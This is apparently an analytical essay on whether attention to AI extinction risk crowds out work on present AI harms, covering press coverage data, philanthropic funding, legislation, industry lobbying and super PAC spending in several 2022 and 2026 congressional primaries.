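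A result about individual readers does not settle what institutions do, for three reasons. First, a participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a committee has limited time, so a hearing on one subject leaves less time for others. Second, the experiment added headlines about extinction without removing any others, so it could not measure what happens when an editor drops a story about, for example, hiring software. Third, participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away, while politicians and grant-makers hear the same themes for months from colleagues, lobbyists and the press. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly judge that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open its effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

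Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies partly on an analysis from the end of 2023 by Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance. Grunewald disclosed that he was closer to the safety camp. He complained that people on both sides had made claims about distraction without looking at any data, and he gathered what he could on Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and new policies.

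He compared search interest in 14 topics before and after existential risk became news that spring. The topics were present harms, such as algorithmic bias, and leading AI-ethics researchers and organisations. Interest in most of them was higher afterwards. He then estimated how interest in each topic changed with interest in existential risk, controlling for interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose with interest in existential risk, while searches for copyright and for "AI ethics" fell slightly. AI-ethics researchers also seem to have gained Twitter followers faster during the burst of news stories about extinction than before it, and Whittaker's and Bender's follower counts jumped.

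Grunewald himself called the statistical evidence weak, because his model leaves out other factors that might affect interest in two topics at once. A lawsuit by authors against an AI company, for instance, would raise searches for copyright the week it was filed. The follower counts may also partly reflect the dispute itself. Journalists covering the extinction statement wanted someone who disagreed with it, so they called Bender and Whittaker. Such publicity brings attention to the critics, but not necessarily to the harms they study.

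### Press coverage

Journalists have written more about AI's dangers since ChatGPT appeared. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles using language of danger or risk rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and that explicit warnings became about three times as common. Many of the later articles mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which, so the increase does not show that extinction came to dominate the coverage.

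Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, measured how often journalists wrote about different AI risks. They collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used a language model to pick out those that described at least one negative effect of AI. This left 16,312 articles from 157 outlets in 27 countries. The model then sorted the effects into categories. An article could fall into several, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

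| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs, deception and election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice the share for all existential risks. Right-wing outlets covered existential risk somewhat more than left-wing ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

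These percentages are approximate. The model's labels matched those of human coders only moderately well, and the researchers kept the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. They retrieved only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls and dead links, so the sample favours free-to-read outlets.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, covers six countries over the same period and gives a less clear-cut picture. It sorts 12,385 articles into a different set of categories. One of these, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", was not among the leading categories overall, but in the United States it appeared in 20.0% of articles, almost level with discrimination and toxic content at 20.2%. The category includes ordinary malfunctions, so the 20.0%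 does not measure coverage of extinction alone. Within it, left-wing outlets wrote mostly about malfunctions, such as how easily people get past ChatGPT's guardrails, while right-wing outlets wrote more about loss of control and the end of humankind.

Critics of the coverage object instead to the prominence of extinction risk. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has documented a tendency in some journalism to foreground possible extinction. One front page about the end of the world may affect public debate more than twenty short reports about a faulty benefits system, but a count of articles gives each the same weight.

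Averages over nearly three years can also hide a short drop in coverage. If stories about bias nearly stopped in May and June 2023 and recovered in the autumn, the totals would barely change. Detecting such a drop would require counting both kinds of story week by week to see whether one fell when the other rose. The two samples of articles end in October 2024, so they don't cover the two years since.

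### Funding

Safety work now has much more philanthropic money than work on present harms. Coefficient Giving alone plans to spend over $1 billion on safety work in 2026. On the present-harms side, ten American foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network announced a coalition called Humanity AI in October 2025 and committed $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, less than a tenth of Coefficient Giving's planned safety spending for 2026.

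The comparison is rough. Humanity AI's subjects include education and culture as well as work and democracy, and its members might have made some of the grants anyway. Neither figure includes spending by universities, governments or companies, which fund research on both kinds of risk. Still, the gap is so large that more accurate figures would not eliminate it.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) also argue that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had directed to safety research. The figure comes from a 2023 forum post, and the grantmaker spent more than that in 2025 alone.

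Safety work takes money from work on present harms only if a donor would otherwise have given it there, and the two fields mostly draw on different donors. Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Jaan Tallinn pay for much of the safety work, while the Ford and MacArthur foundations have been the main supporters of AI-ethics organisations. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, the money would more likely go to its other causes, such as global health, than to Timnit Gebru's institute. Malaria charities may therefore have the strongest complaint about losing money to AI safety.

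The grants Grunewald collected are consistent with this. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement, it gave $1.33 million over three. The yearly amount rose from $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose over the same period from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest but set no timetable. Humanity AI is the larger successor to that pledge.

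Funders gave more to AI-ethics work as talk of extinction increased. ChatGPT is probably the main reason, since it made questions about AI more urgent to foundations. The talk of extinction may also have helped, if foundations saw one camp's money and wanted to balance it. Under either explanation, it is hard to argue that AI-ethics work lost funding, although grants this large take months to arrange and those of 2023 could not yet show a slow loss of interest. The $500 million in 2025 is better evidence on that point.

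Crowding out is more plausible where both kinds of work are paid for from one budget, as at AI companies. Loi and colleagues looked at job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025 and thought that both companies put substantial resources into speculative scenarios, with fewer research posts on effects on society. They did not publish a count, and one day's advertisements are weak evidence of whom a company employs, but a company does choose between hiring one kind of researcher and another. Governments also make such choices, and AlgorithmWatch gives the example of the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems follow human goals, in which the British government's AI Security Institute is a partner.

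Researchers are also scarce. A computer science graduate who takes a well-paid fellowship in AI safety cannot spend the same year auditing welfare software. This could be the main way the funding gap does damage, but nobody seems to have measured it. Measuring it would require finding out what applicants for safety fellowships would have done if turned down.

### Lawmakers' time

The best evidence for the distraction argument comes from international meetings. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that there is a "visibility gap" between documented harms and the subjects governments discuss. Their main examples are Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, the G7's talks on rules for advanced AI. They say a narrow, technical idea of safety dominated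 both, and that organisers put speculative catastrophes first.

The summit's programme supports them. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The British organisers defended the choice in advance, saying that they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, and that existing international processes and each country's own laws could deal with those better. Swoboda and colleagues also expect such a focus at an international meeting, and compare climate summits, where delegates put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution.

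That fairly explains why a summit might have such a programme, but it only partly answers the complaint. An international meeting gives status to whatever it discusses, and officials go home with new contacts and commitments on that subject. Present harms can also cross borders. The workers who filter a chatbot's worst output are often in a different country from the company that sells it, which makes their treatment a natural subject for a summit.

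Domínguez Hernández and colleagues give much stronger evidence that the harms are real than that governments neglected them. They reviewed 167 papers on the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and sorted the harms documented there into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. They did not review the agendas of parliaments or ministries in the same way, so their claim about governance rests on the two examples and on other critics who share their view.

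National lawmaking in the United States did address present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI came out two days before the British summit and covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more dangerous capabilities. Buolamwini, who had just warned that legislative attention was being diverted, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November 2023, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, election interference, workers' rights, privacy, and liability for AI-generated content.

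Introducing a bill takes little effort and most bills never pass, so the list shows that members of Congress still had present harms in mind, but not how they spent their time. Laws that passed are better evidence. In 2025 Congress enacted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That autumn California enacted a safety law for developers of the most powerful models and, within weeks, a law on companion chatbots, so at least in that state the same legislators found time for both.

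Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, ending its provisions on both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. He wanted less regulation of both kinds.

An earlier Californian bill is harder to interpret. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, signed several measures against deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said that it might burden the state's companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised systems that could prove just as disruptive, which is close to the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues treat the veto as evidence that politicians are not fixated on the future, but it is evidence only about Newsom, since the legislature had passed the bill. Legislators and their staff had also spent many hours on it, which is the kind of diversion Buolamwini was worried about, though it is unknown whether the staff would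 otherwise have worked on biased software or on an unrelated issue such as water rights.

### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues set the distraction argument out formally, as philosophers do, and test each step. In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation;
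- it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows from the two together.

Swoboda and colleagues ask the same three questions about each claimed effect of talk about existential risk: whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this rise, since it attracted investors first and prompted the worry about existential risk afterwards. More investment could also pay for work on both existential risk and present harms. Executives already dominate policy discussions in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy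 did so by playing down risks, so talk of existential risk may not explain the influence of AI executives either.

Their answer on the companies is weaker. They point out that in 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate pictures from Gemini "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also note that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using contracts to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. But withdrawing an embarrassing feature does not show how a company talks to legislators, and a company that silences its staff can still talk publicly about superintelligence when that suits it.

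Against the second premise, they say that more attention and resources for one subject don't always mean less for another. They concede that some trade-offs exist. For instance, someone worried about present harms might want developers to work on removing bias and abuse from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that work does nothing to reduce the larger danger. They conclude that the claims behind the argument are "largely unsupported".

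That conclusion is reasonable about the argument they reconstructed, but existential-risk talk could distract from present harms even if that argument fails. It could distract legislators without increasing investment, and just one of the four effects might be enough. To reject the distraction claim itself, Swoboda and colleagues rely on Grunewald's evidence, Biden's order and the Californian laws. These show that present harms still received attention, but not how much more they would have received without talk of existential risk.

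Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Catholic University of Leuven and at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The other six list only universities, a business school and a military academy. The paper on the visibility gap, which takes the opposite side, has twelve authors, eleven of whom worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. One of them, Mhairi Aitken, had made the distraction argument in *New Scientist* in June 2023. These affiliations don't make either paper's reasoning better or worse, but they are a reason to check which examples each group chose, and both groups chose examples that supported their own case.

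### Attempts to join the two agendas

AlgorithmWatch takes a position between the camps. Loi and colleagues say that future people matter and that they take long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models, but they refuse to make AGI the sole focus. In their view, people who treat AGI as inevitable present a political choice as a fact of nature, so the public debates how to control superintelligence and never whether to build it. That complaint fits OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom they quote, but not the safety groups that want to ban superintelligence, because those groups would not seek a ban if they thought it was inevitable.

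Their other main objection is to putting a number on the risk. They argue that a probability of extinction from AI, unlike a coin's known chance of landing heads, is a collection of experts' opinions about something that has never happened, and that writing it as a percentage hides how little anyone knows. They are right about where the numbers come from. But a government that does nothing about extinction is also relying on an opinion, that the probability is too low to matter, and it has no better data to support it.

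Loi and colleagues think that work on present harms and research on long-term safety could inform each other in theory. They say this fails in practice because extinction outweighs any violation of rights today in the longtermist calculation, so "one framework is designed to override the other". This is a sound objection to strong longtermism, but it applies less to someone who worries about AI for the sake of people now alive.

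Another way to join the two agendas is to argue that present harms themselves raise the risk of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) does this. A risk factor makes some other catastrophe more likely or harder to stop, but does not destroy humanity by itself. Systems already in use might be risk factors if they weaken the institutions that a society needs in an emergency. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, co-author of the study of how the two fields write about each other, calls existential risk that builds up from many smaller harms "accumulative", to distinguish it from the "decisive" kind that comes from a single takeover.

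Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues sketch a path from human rights violations to collapse. The violations erode democracy, weaker democracies fail to coordinate, and countries that cannot coordinate cannot deal with an existential threat. They call this as plausible a route to collapse as an AI with the wrong goals, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They admit that this needs research.

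The argument gives safety groups a reason of their own to care about deepfakes in elections, and it gives AI-ethics researchers a reason to be interested in existential risk. But it may not change anyone's priorities, because each step in the chain is uncertain and the uncertainty compounds. If, for illustration, each of the three steps had a one in ten chance of following from the last, the whole chain would have a one in a thousand chance.

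0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The chance of getting from the first violation to the catastrophe is then one in a thousand. A safety researcher who thinks a direct loss of control is far more likely than that will keep working on the direct route. An AI-ethics researcher may instead object that if a wrongful arrest matters because it slightly raises the chance of human extinction, the person arrested has become a means to an end. Buolamwini and others set out to oppose that ranking of harms.

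The two camps can still want the same measures for different reasons, as some civil-rights groups and unions have found in joint campaigns. An independent audit can check a system for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, and a rule that makes companies liable for damage applies whichever kind of damage the legislator had in mind. Grunewald ended his analysis by doubting that the quarrel over distraction was worth having. He argued that if both sides agreed on how likely extinction is, they would mostly agree on how much attention it deserves. He is probably right about the cause of the quarrel, but a foundation or committee with a fixed budget still has to divide it before anyone settles how likely extinction is.

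### How well each claim stands up

Researchers have experimentally tested only the claim about public concern, and the results count against it. There may still be a small or slow effect, but critics can no longer assume that readers who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias.

Existential risk took up too small a share of press articles up to October 2024 to have pushed present harms out of the news overall. The data can't rule out that it displaced them from front pages or during a few weeks in 2023.

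The funding gap is large and growing. The claim that it comes at the expense of work on present harms is unsupported for foundation money, because the two sides have different donors and both have received more money. The question remains open for company budgets, public research money and the supply of trained people.

Critics have their best case on lawmakers' time, since the organisers of the Bletchley Park summit deliberately gave most of its discussion of risk to extreme dangers. But in the United States, legislators kept proposing and passing laws on present harms during the same period. Nobody has measured how much time legislators spent on other bills at the expense of those laws, or whether an office that turned away a safety group spent the time it saved on present harms such as biased mortgage decisions.

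## Does existential-risk work serve technology billionaires?

Critics who believe that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms often argue that it benefits a few very rich men who own parts of AI companies and also fund work on extinction risk. Timnit Gebru made this case in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, published in Wired in 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. She named seven billionaires who had committed money to preventing an AI apocalypse: Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Ben Delo. Musk and Thiel helped to found OpenAI, whose GPT-3 model set off a race to build larger language models. In her account, people who said they were making AI safe had funded the spread of dangerous systems.

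In October 2026, after the Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", The New Republic also criticised effective altruism, though the magazine dislikes the Trump administration. It argued that effective altruism, especially in its longtermist form, comes close to a "moral permission structure" that celebrates wealth and excuses luxury as a step towards a better future. It made an exception for followers with some humility, who it said often fund worthy projects.

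Critics who say existential-risk work serves technology billionaires usually mean one of three things. Some say that talk of extinction advertises AI, because a machine that could end the human race must be able to do much else. Others say that such talk produces rules only the largest firms can afford to follow. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own benefit. Still others say that longtermism gives rich people a moral excuse for being rich. Gebru's essay is closest to the claim about advertising, since she describes companies billing harmful models as steps towards a beneficial AGI. *The New Republic* mainly makes the claim about wealth.

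### Shares, family and staff

The ties between AI companies and the people who fund safety groups are closest at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Most of its early funding came from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, according to Gebru. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold Bankman-Fried's stake in 2024. If Tallinn and Moskovitz have kept theirs, they own part of a company that their grants help keep in check.

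Family ties also connect Anthropic to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy. Her brother Dario is Anthropic's chief executive. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela and shared a house with Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

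More money may soon flow the same way. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, expects people who have become rich from AI to give through a few organisations aligned with effective altruism, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Safety groups that rely on those funders would then have larger budgets whenever AI companies' shares rose.

These facts give some donors a motive to advertise AI or to shape its regulation, but they don't show that anyone acted on it. Whether a grant serves a donor's financial interest also depends on what the recipient does. Suppose someone holds $1 billion of shares in an AI company and gives $1 million to a campaign with a 1% chance of winning a halt that makes those shares worthless. The gift costs the donor $1 million plus an expected $10 million in share value. Tallinn's grant process pays PauseAI Global to campaign for a halt, which is hard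 to explain as an attempt to protect an investment in Anthropic. Grants to test models for dangerous capabilities are weaker evidence of independence, because a company can advertise that its product passed.

### Does talk of extinction sell AI?

An executive who warns that his company's AI may escape human control also tells investors how powerful he expects it to be. The warning may attract their money even if he is sincere, so proof of his sincerity would not fully answer the critics. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement in 2023 while their companies were competing for customers.

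The claim that existential-risk work serves technology billionaires does not easily explain the employees who leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a social media post that said his colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* asked whether this was a cry for help, a personal-branding stunt or "a marketing gimmick", and concluded that it was impossible to say. The same article describes Democrats loudly demanding new regulation in response, which would have been a serious drawback for Anthropic if it had planned the resignation as publicity.

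Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and is very worried about AI, gives another example. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Mowshowitz also notes that most of the speakers in interviews about existential risk by Palisade Research, a safety group, were former employees of AI laboratories. He says companies discourage current staff from talking about the subject, mostly through social pressure, and argues that they would not do this if the warnings were marketing or an attempt at regulatory capture.

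The resignations are good evidence that some warnings are sincere, since people gave up well-paid jobs to make them. Mowshowitz's argument about silence is weaker. Current employees may say less because the most worried have already left. A company might also want its chief executive to talk about extinction in general terms while stopping engineers from describing a particular failure, which would fit the marketing theory quite well.

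Public opinion suggests that the warnings now do the industry more harm than good. Mowshowitz quotes figures from the Democratic pollster David Shor showing that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that large majorities in both parties want immediate government action. Investors may react differently from voters, and a frightening product can still be profitable. But Swoboda and colleagues argued that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the 2023 investment boom than fear of extinction.

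The claim about advertising therefore applies at most to executives with something to sell. It does not explain why academics, former employees and campaigners for a ban say the same things.

### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Regulatory capture can work through the cost of compliance. Suppose obeying a safety law costs any AI developer $10 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend a thousandth of it on compliance, while a start-up with $5 million in the bank would have to close. The large company could then charge more because it had fewer competitors.

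*“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a post on the left-leaning finance blog Naked Capitalism, applies this reasoning to AI. It responds to reports that donors close to effective altruism were paying fellows to work in Congress. The post says that computing power was getting cheaper and that a law firm might soon train a small model on its own letters. It argues that promoters of AI risk were creating a panic so that only "safe hands", meaning the big technology companies, could develop the technology.

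Whether a law has this effect depends largely on whom it covers. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, requires major AI companies to publish their safety protocols, disclose safety breaches and report on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people. The Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Neither would have required anything of the law firm. A licensing requirement for training the most powerful models would be a better example of what the blog feared, because it could stop a new company from competing with OpenAI. A permanent ban on superintelligence would instead hurt the companies closest to building it.

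OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the Californian bill, though the largest companies ought to want safety laws if such laws protected them. Birnbaum reports in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have lobbied aggressively against state safety rules across the country, arguing that the rules could hamper innovation and put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

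Much of the industry's political money goes through Leading the Future, a super PAC that Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz founded. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) traces $25 million of the fund's money to Brockman and his wife and $100 million to one of Silicon Valley's biggest venture capital firms, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir, is another donor. By September 2026 the fund's Democratic arm, Think Big, had intervened in 15 Democratic primaries.

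Leading the Future says that it supports regulation but wants Congress to lead. It is reasonable to want a single national law, which would spare companies from following fifty different state laws. But one law would also be easier to influence than fifty, and a weak one that companies had helped to write would be a clear case of regulatory capture. On present evidence, critics who fear that kind of influence have more reason to watch Leading the Future than to watch the safety groups.

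Anthropic is the exception, and critics can still point to it to support the charge. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the non-profit to counter Leading the Future. By September, The New Republic put Anthropic's gifts for the year at $40 million. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation.

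This could be self-interest. Anthropic already publishes its safety protocols, so a law requiring them costs it little and may burden a less careful competitor. But OpenAI publishes protocols too, and its president pays to defeat people who write such laws. The cost of compliance alone doesn't explain why the two companies evidently disagree about regulation.

Anthropic's gift does not pay directly for election advertisements, although much of the press assumed that it did. The company told Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that it had barred Public First Action from using the first $20 million to influence federal elections (*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). It revealed this only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors.

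The restricted money can still help candidates indirectly. If Anthropic pays for a non-profit's educational work, the non-profit can spend other donors' money on elections. Under tax rules, a non-profit of this kind usually has to keep political activity below half of its spending, so every dollar it spends on education lets it spend almost another dollar on politics. Education can also look a lot like campaigning. Public First Action ran advertisements saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. Think Big, on the other side, also endorsed Gottheimer.

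For most of the industry, then, companies' behaviour is evidence against the claim of regulatory capture. Capture remains possible in Anthropic's case, and the Trump administration's allies emphasise that possibility when they speak of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". But a law that suits Anthropic may still be a good one, and readers can judge that from its text.

### Does the philosophy excuse great wealth?

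Bankman-Fried was the best-known practitioner of "earning to give", the effective altruist term for getting rich in order to give the money away. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, which appeared before FTX collapsed, he had founded FTX expressly to give away 99% of his wealth. *The New Republic* says that he admitted to a journalist after the collapse that the altruism was a cover for the pursuit of wealth and power.

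The same magazine gave an example of how effective altruists compare causes. A programme that helps former prisoners find work costs $10,000 a week. A mosquito net costs $2 to $5, and 600 nets save one child's life, so the programme's weekly budget could save up to eight children. But *MIT Technology Review* reports that GiveWell directed $187 million to malaria nets and medicine in 2021 and estimated that this saved 36,000 lives, or about $5,200 per life. At that price, $10,000 would save about two lives.

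*The New Republic* uses the comparison to show how the philosophy can make a worthwhile local charity look immoral, but the same philosophy makes luxury look much worse.

$100 million ÷ $5,200 ≈ 19,000 lives

An effective altruist who buys a $100 million yacht has, by his own reasoning, let about 19,000 people die that the money could have saved. Someone who follows effective altruism consistently can't excuse opulence, whatever Bankman-Fried did.

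The philosophy objects much less to how a fortune is made or to the power that comes with giving it away. If a billionaire's money does the most good when he follows the calculations, they provide no reason to give voters a share in the decision. *MIT Technology Review* calls the movement a conservative project because it concentrates decisions in a small set of technocrats. It adds that tax law lets rich donors control their giving while reducing public revenue and accountability. The magazine acknowledges that the tax law favours every large foundation, including those that pay for research on AI's present harms.

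The claim about wealth is partly right as a criticism of the longtermist movement and its donors, but it has no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction. It also barely applies to a safety group that never adopted longtermism, except that the group takes those donors' money. Democratic voters and politicians have had several chances to show how much they mind groups taking it.

### Oregon, 2022

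In early 2022, television advertisements for Carrick Flynn began to appear in Oregon's 6th congressional district, which was new and had no incumbent. Few people there had heard of him. He had grown up in the state, but he had also worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. Protect Our Future, a political action committee that Bankman-Fried had set up, spent $11 million supporting Flynn for the Democratic nomination, an extraordinary amount for a House primary.

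*MIT Technology Review* describes him as effective altruism's first candidate for political office. His platform prioritized economic growth and preparing for pandemics and other disasters. The magazine reports that many Oregonians found this far-fetched, even during a pandemic, but that his funding bothered people more. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds" in a local newspaper, another thought he was a Russian bot, and many suspected that he was a tool of outside financial interests, particularly cryptocurrency.

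The party's own leaders made the suspicion worse. In April the House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to House Democratic leaders, spent nearly $1 million on advertisements for Flynn. Bankman-Fried was one of its large donors that election cycle, and the PAC normally spends its money on races against Republicans. The other Democratic candidates protested together. BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, was supporting Andrea Salinas, a state legislator and the daughter of a Mexican immigrant. It also objected, saying that party money was going to a political newcomer when the district had a strong Latina candidate.

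Salinas promised better protections for workers and stronger gun laws. She won the primary in May with about twice as many votes as Flynn and took the seat in November.

The Oregon race is the clearest example of a donor's money putting Democrats off, and it happened six months before FTX collapsed, when the fraud was not yet known. But they objected to a billionaire from outside the state, to cryptocurrency and to the party's treatment of a Latina candidate. Longtermism came up mainly as another thing that made Flynn seem strange, and AI hardly came up.

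A second primary on the same day suggests that the candidate mattered as much as the donor, and that voters could overlook the money if they already knew the candidate. In North Carolina's 4th district, Protect Our Future spent just over $1 million for Valerie Foushee, a state legislator and former county commissioner. AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby, spent a further $2.1 million through its super PAC. The spending drew a backlash there too, mostly over AIPAC, but Foushee beat Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner, by 47% to 37%.

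### New York, 2026

Alex Bores's 2026 campaign for Congress was a better test of how Democrats treat money from donors concerned about AI. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and the main sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran in Manhattan's 12th district on a promise to regulate AI. His programme included independent safety tests for the most advanced models and a possible "kill switch" if development turned catastrophic.

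Leading the Future set out to make an example of Alex Bores, and groups on the other side defended him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the main sums of money involved.

| Group | Known backing | Position on Bores | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz, Perplexity | Against | More than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Part of the Public First network | For | More than $13 million |
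| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive and Anthropic investor | For | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people with links to effective altruism and AI safety | For | $2.5 million |

Bores lost on 23 June by about four points to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, who had 39% of the vote. The result is weak evidence that voters rejected the safety money, because Lasher was always the favourite. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and the governor had endorsed him, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor and a billionaire, put at least $10 million behind his campaign. Leading the Future's attacks had made Bores famous, and his chance of winning on a prediction market rose from 10% when the group entered the race to 31% the day before the vote.

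The AI industry paid for many of those attacks, even when they sounded as if they came from the left. Leading the Future's advertisements criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, which many Democrats dislike for its work on immigration enforcement. Bores said he had left the company because of that work. Leading the Future had itself taken money from one of Palantir's founders. The group also told voters that Bores was the only candidate who was bought and paid for. In the Associated Press's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026), its co-leader Josh Vlasto blamed "Anthropic, its investors and the dark-money groups it funds".

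Bores's Democratic rivals then adopted the argument. At debates they called him a pawn in a corporate battle, according to Fortune (2026), and Jack Schlossberg, who finished a distant third, told him that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". There is no sign that the industry paid Schlossberg to say this. But he repeated a line that Leading the Future had spent months and millions of dollars promoting, so his remark is poor evidence that Democrats would have objected to the money unprompted.

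Lasher's victory speech is better evidence. He told "the two big AI companies" that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on children, jobs or the environment. By then he had no opponent to beat, and he rejected both sides' money equally. Fortune (2026) reported that he then pledged to follow the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores. He was willing to support the policy while distancing himself from the companies. He can't have objected to billionaires as such, given how much Bloomberg had spent on his behalf.

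### North Carolina, 2026

The left attacked safety-linked money much more directly in North Carolina, where Allam challenged Foushee again in the 3 March primary. Foushee was now the incumbent and co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI. Bernie Sanders and Justice Democrats, a group that backs left-wing challengers, supported Allam. She had also endorsed Sanders's proposal for a national moratorium on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, while residents were fighting plans for one near the town of Apex.

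About 250 voters wrote to the candidates in February, asking them to refuse money from AI companies and their executives. Dayen (2026) reports in *The American Prospect* that the voters cited Bankman-Fried's support for Foushee four years earlier. Allam agreed, but Foushee made no such promise. Within days Jobs and Democracy PAC, which later supported Bores, began advertising for Foushee, eventually spending over $1.3 million.

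The group described itself as "Supporting Democrats who put people before Big Tech". Allam said at a press conference that voters could see right through the name (quoted in a second article by Dayen, 2026). Justice Democrats emailed supporters under the heading *Don't let an AI super PAC buy this election* (2026). In her last advertisement, Allam said the money came from "the same AI corporation who powered Trump's attacks on Iran", a reference to reports that the military had used Claude in the strikes that weekend. Progressive organisations, small donors and a committee opposed to AIPAC paid for her side of the campaign. Leading the Future had no part in it.

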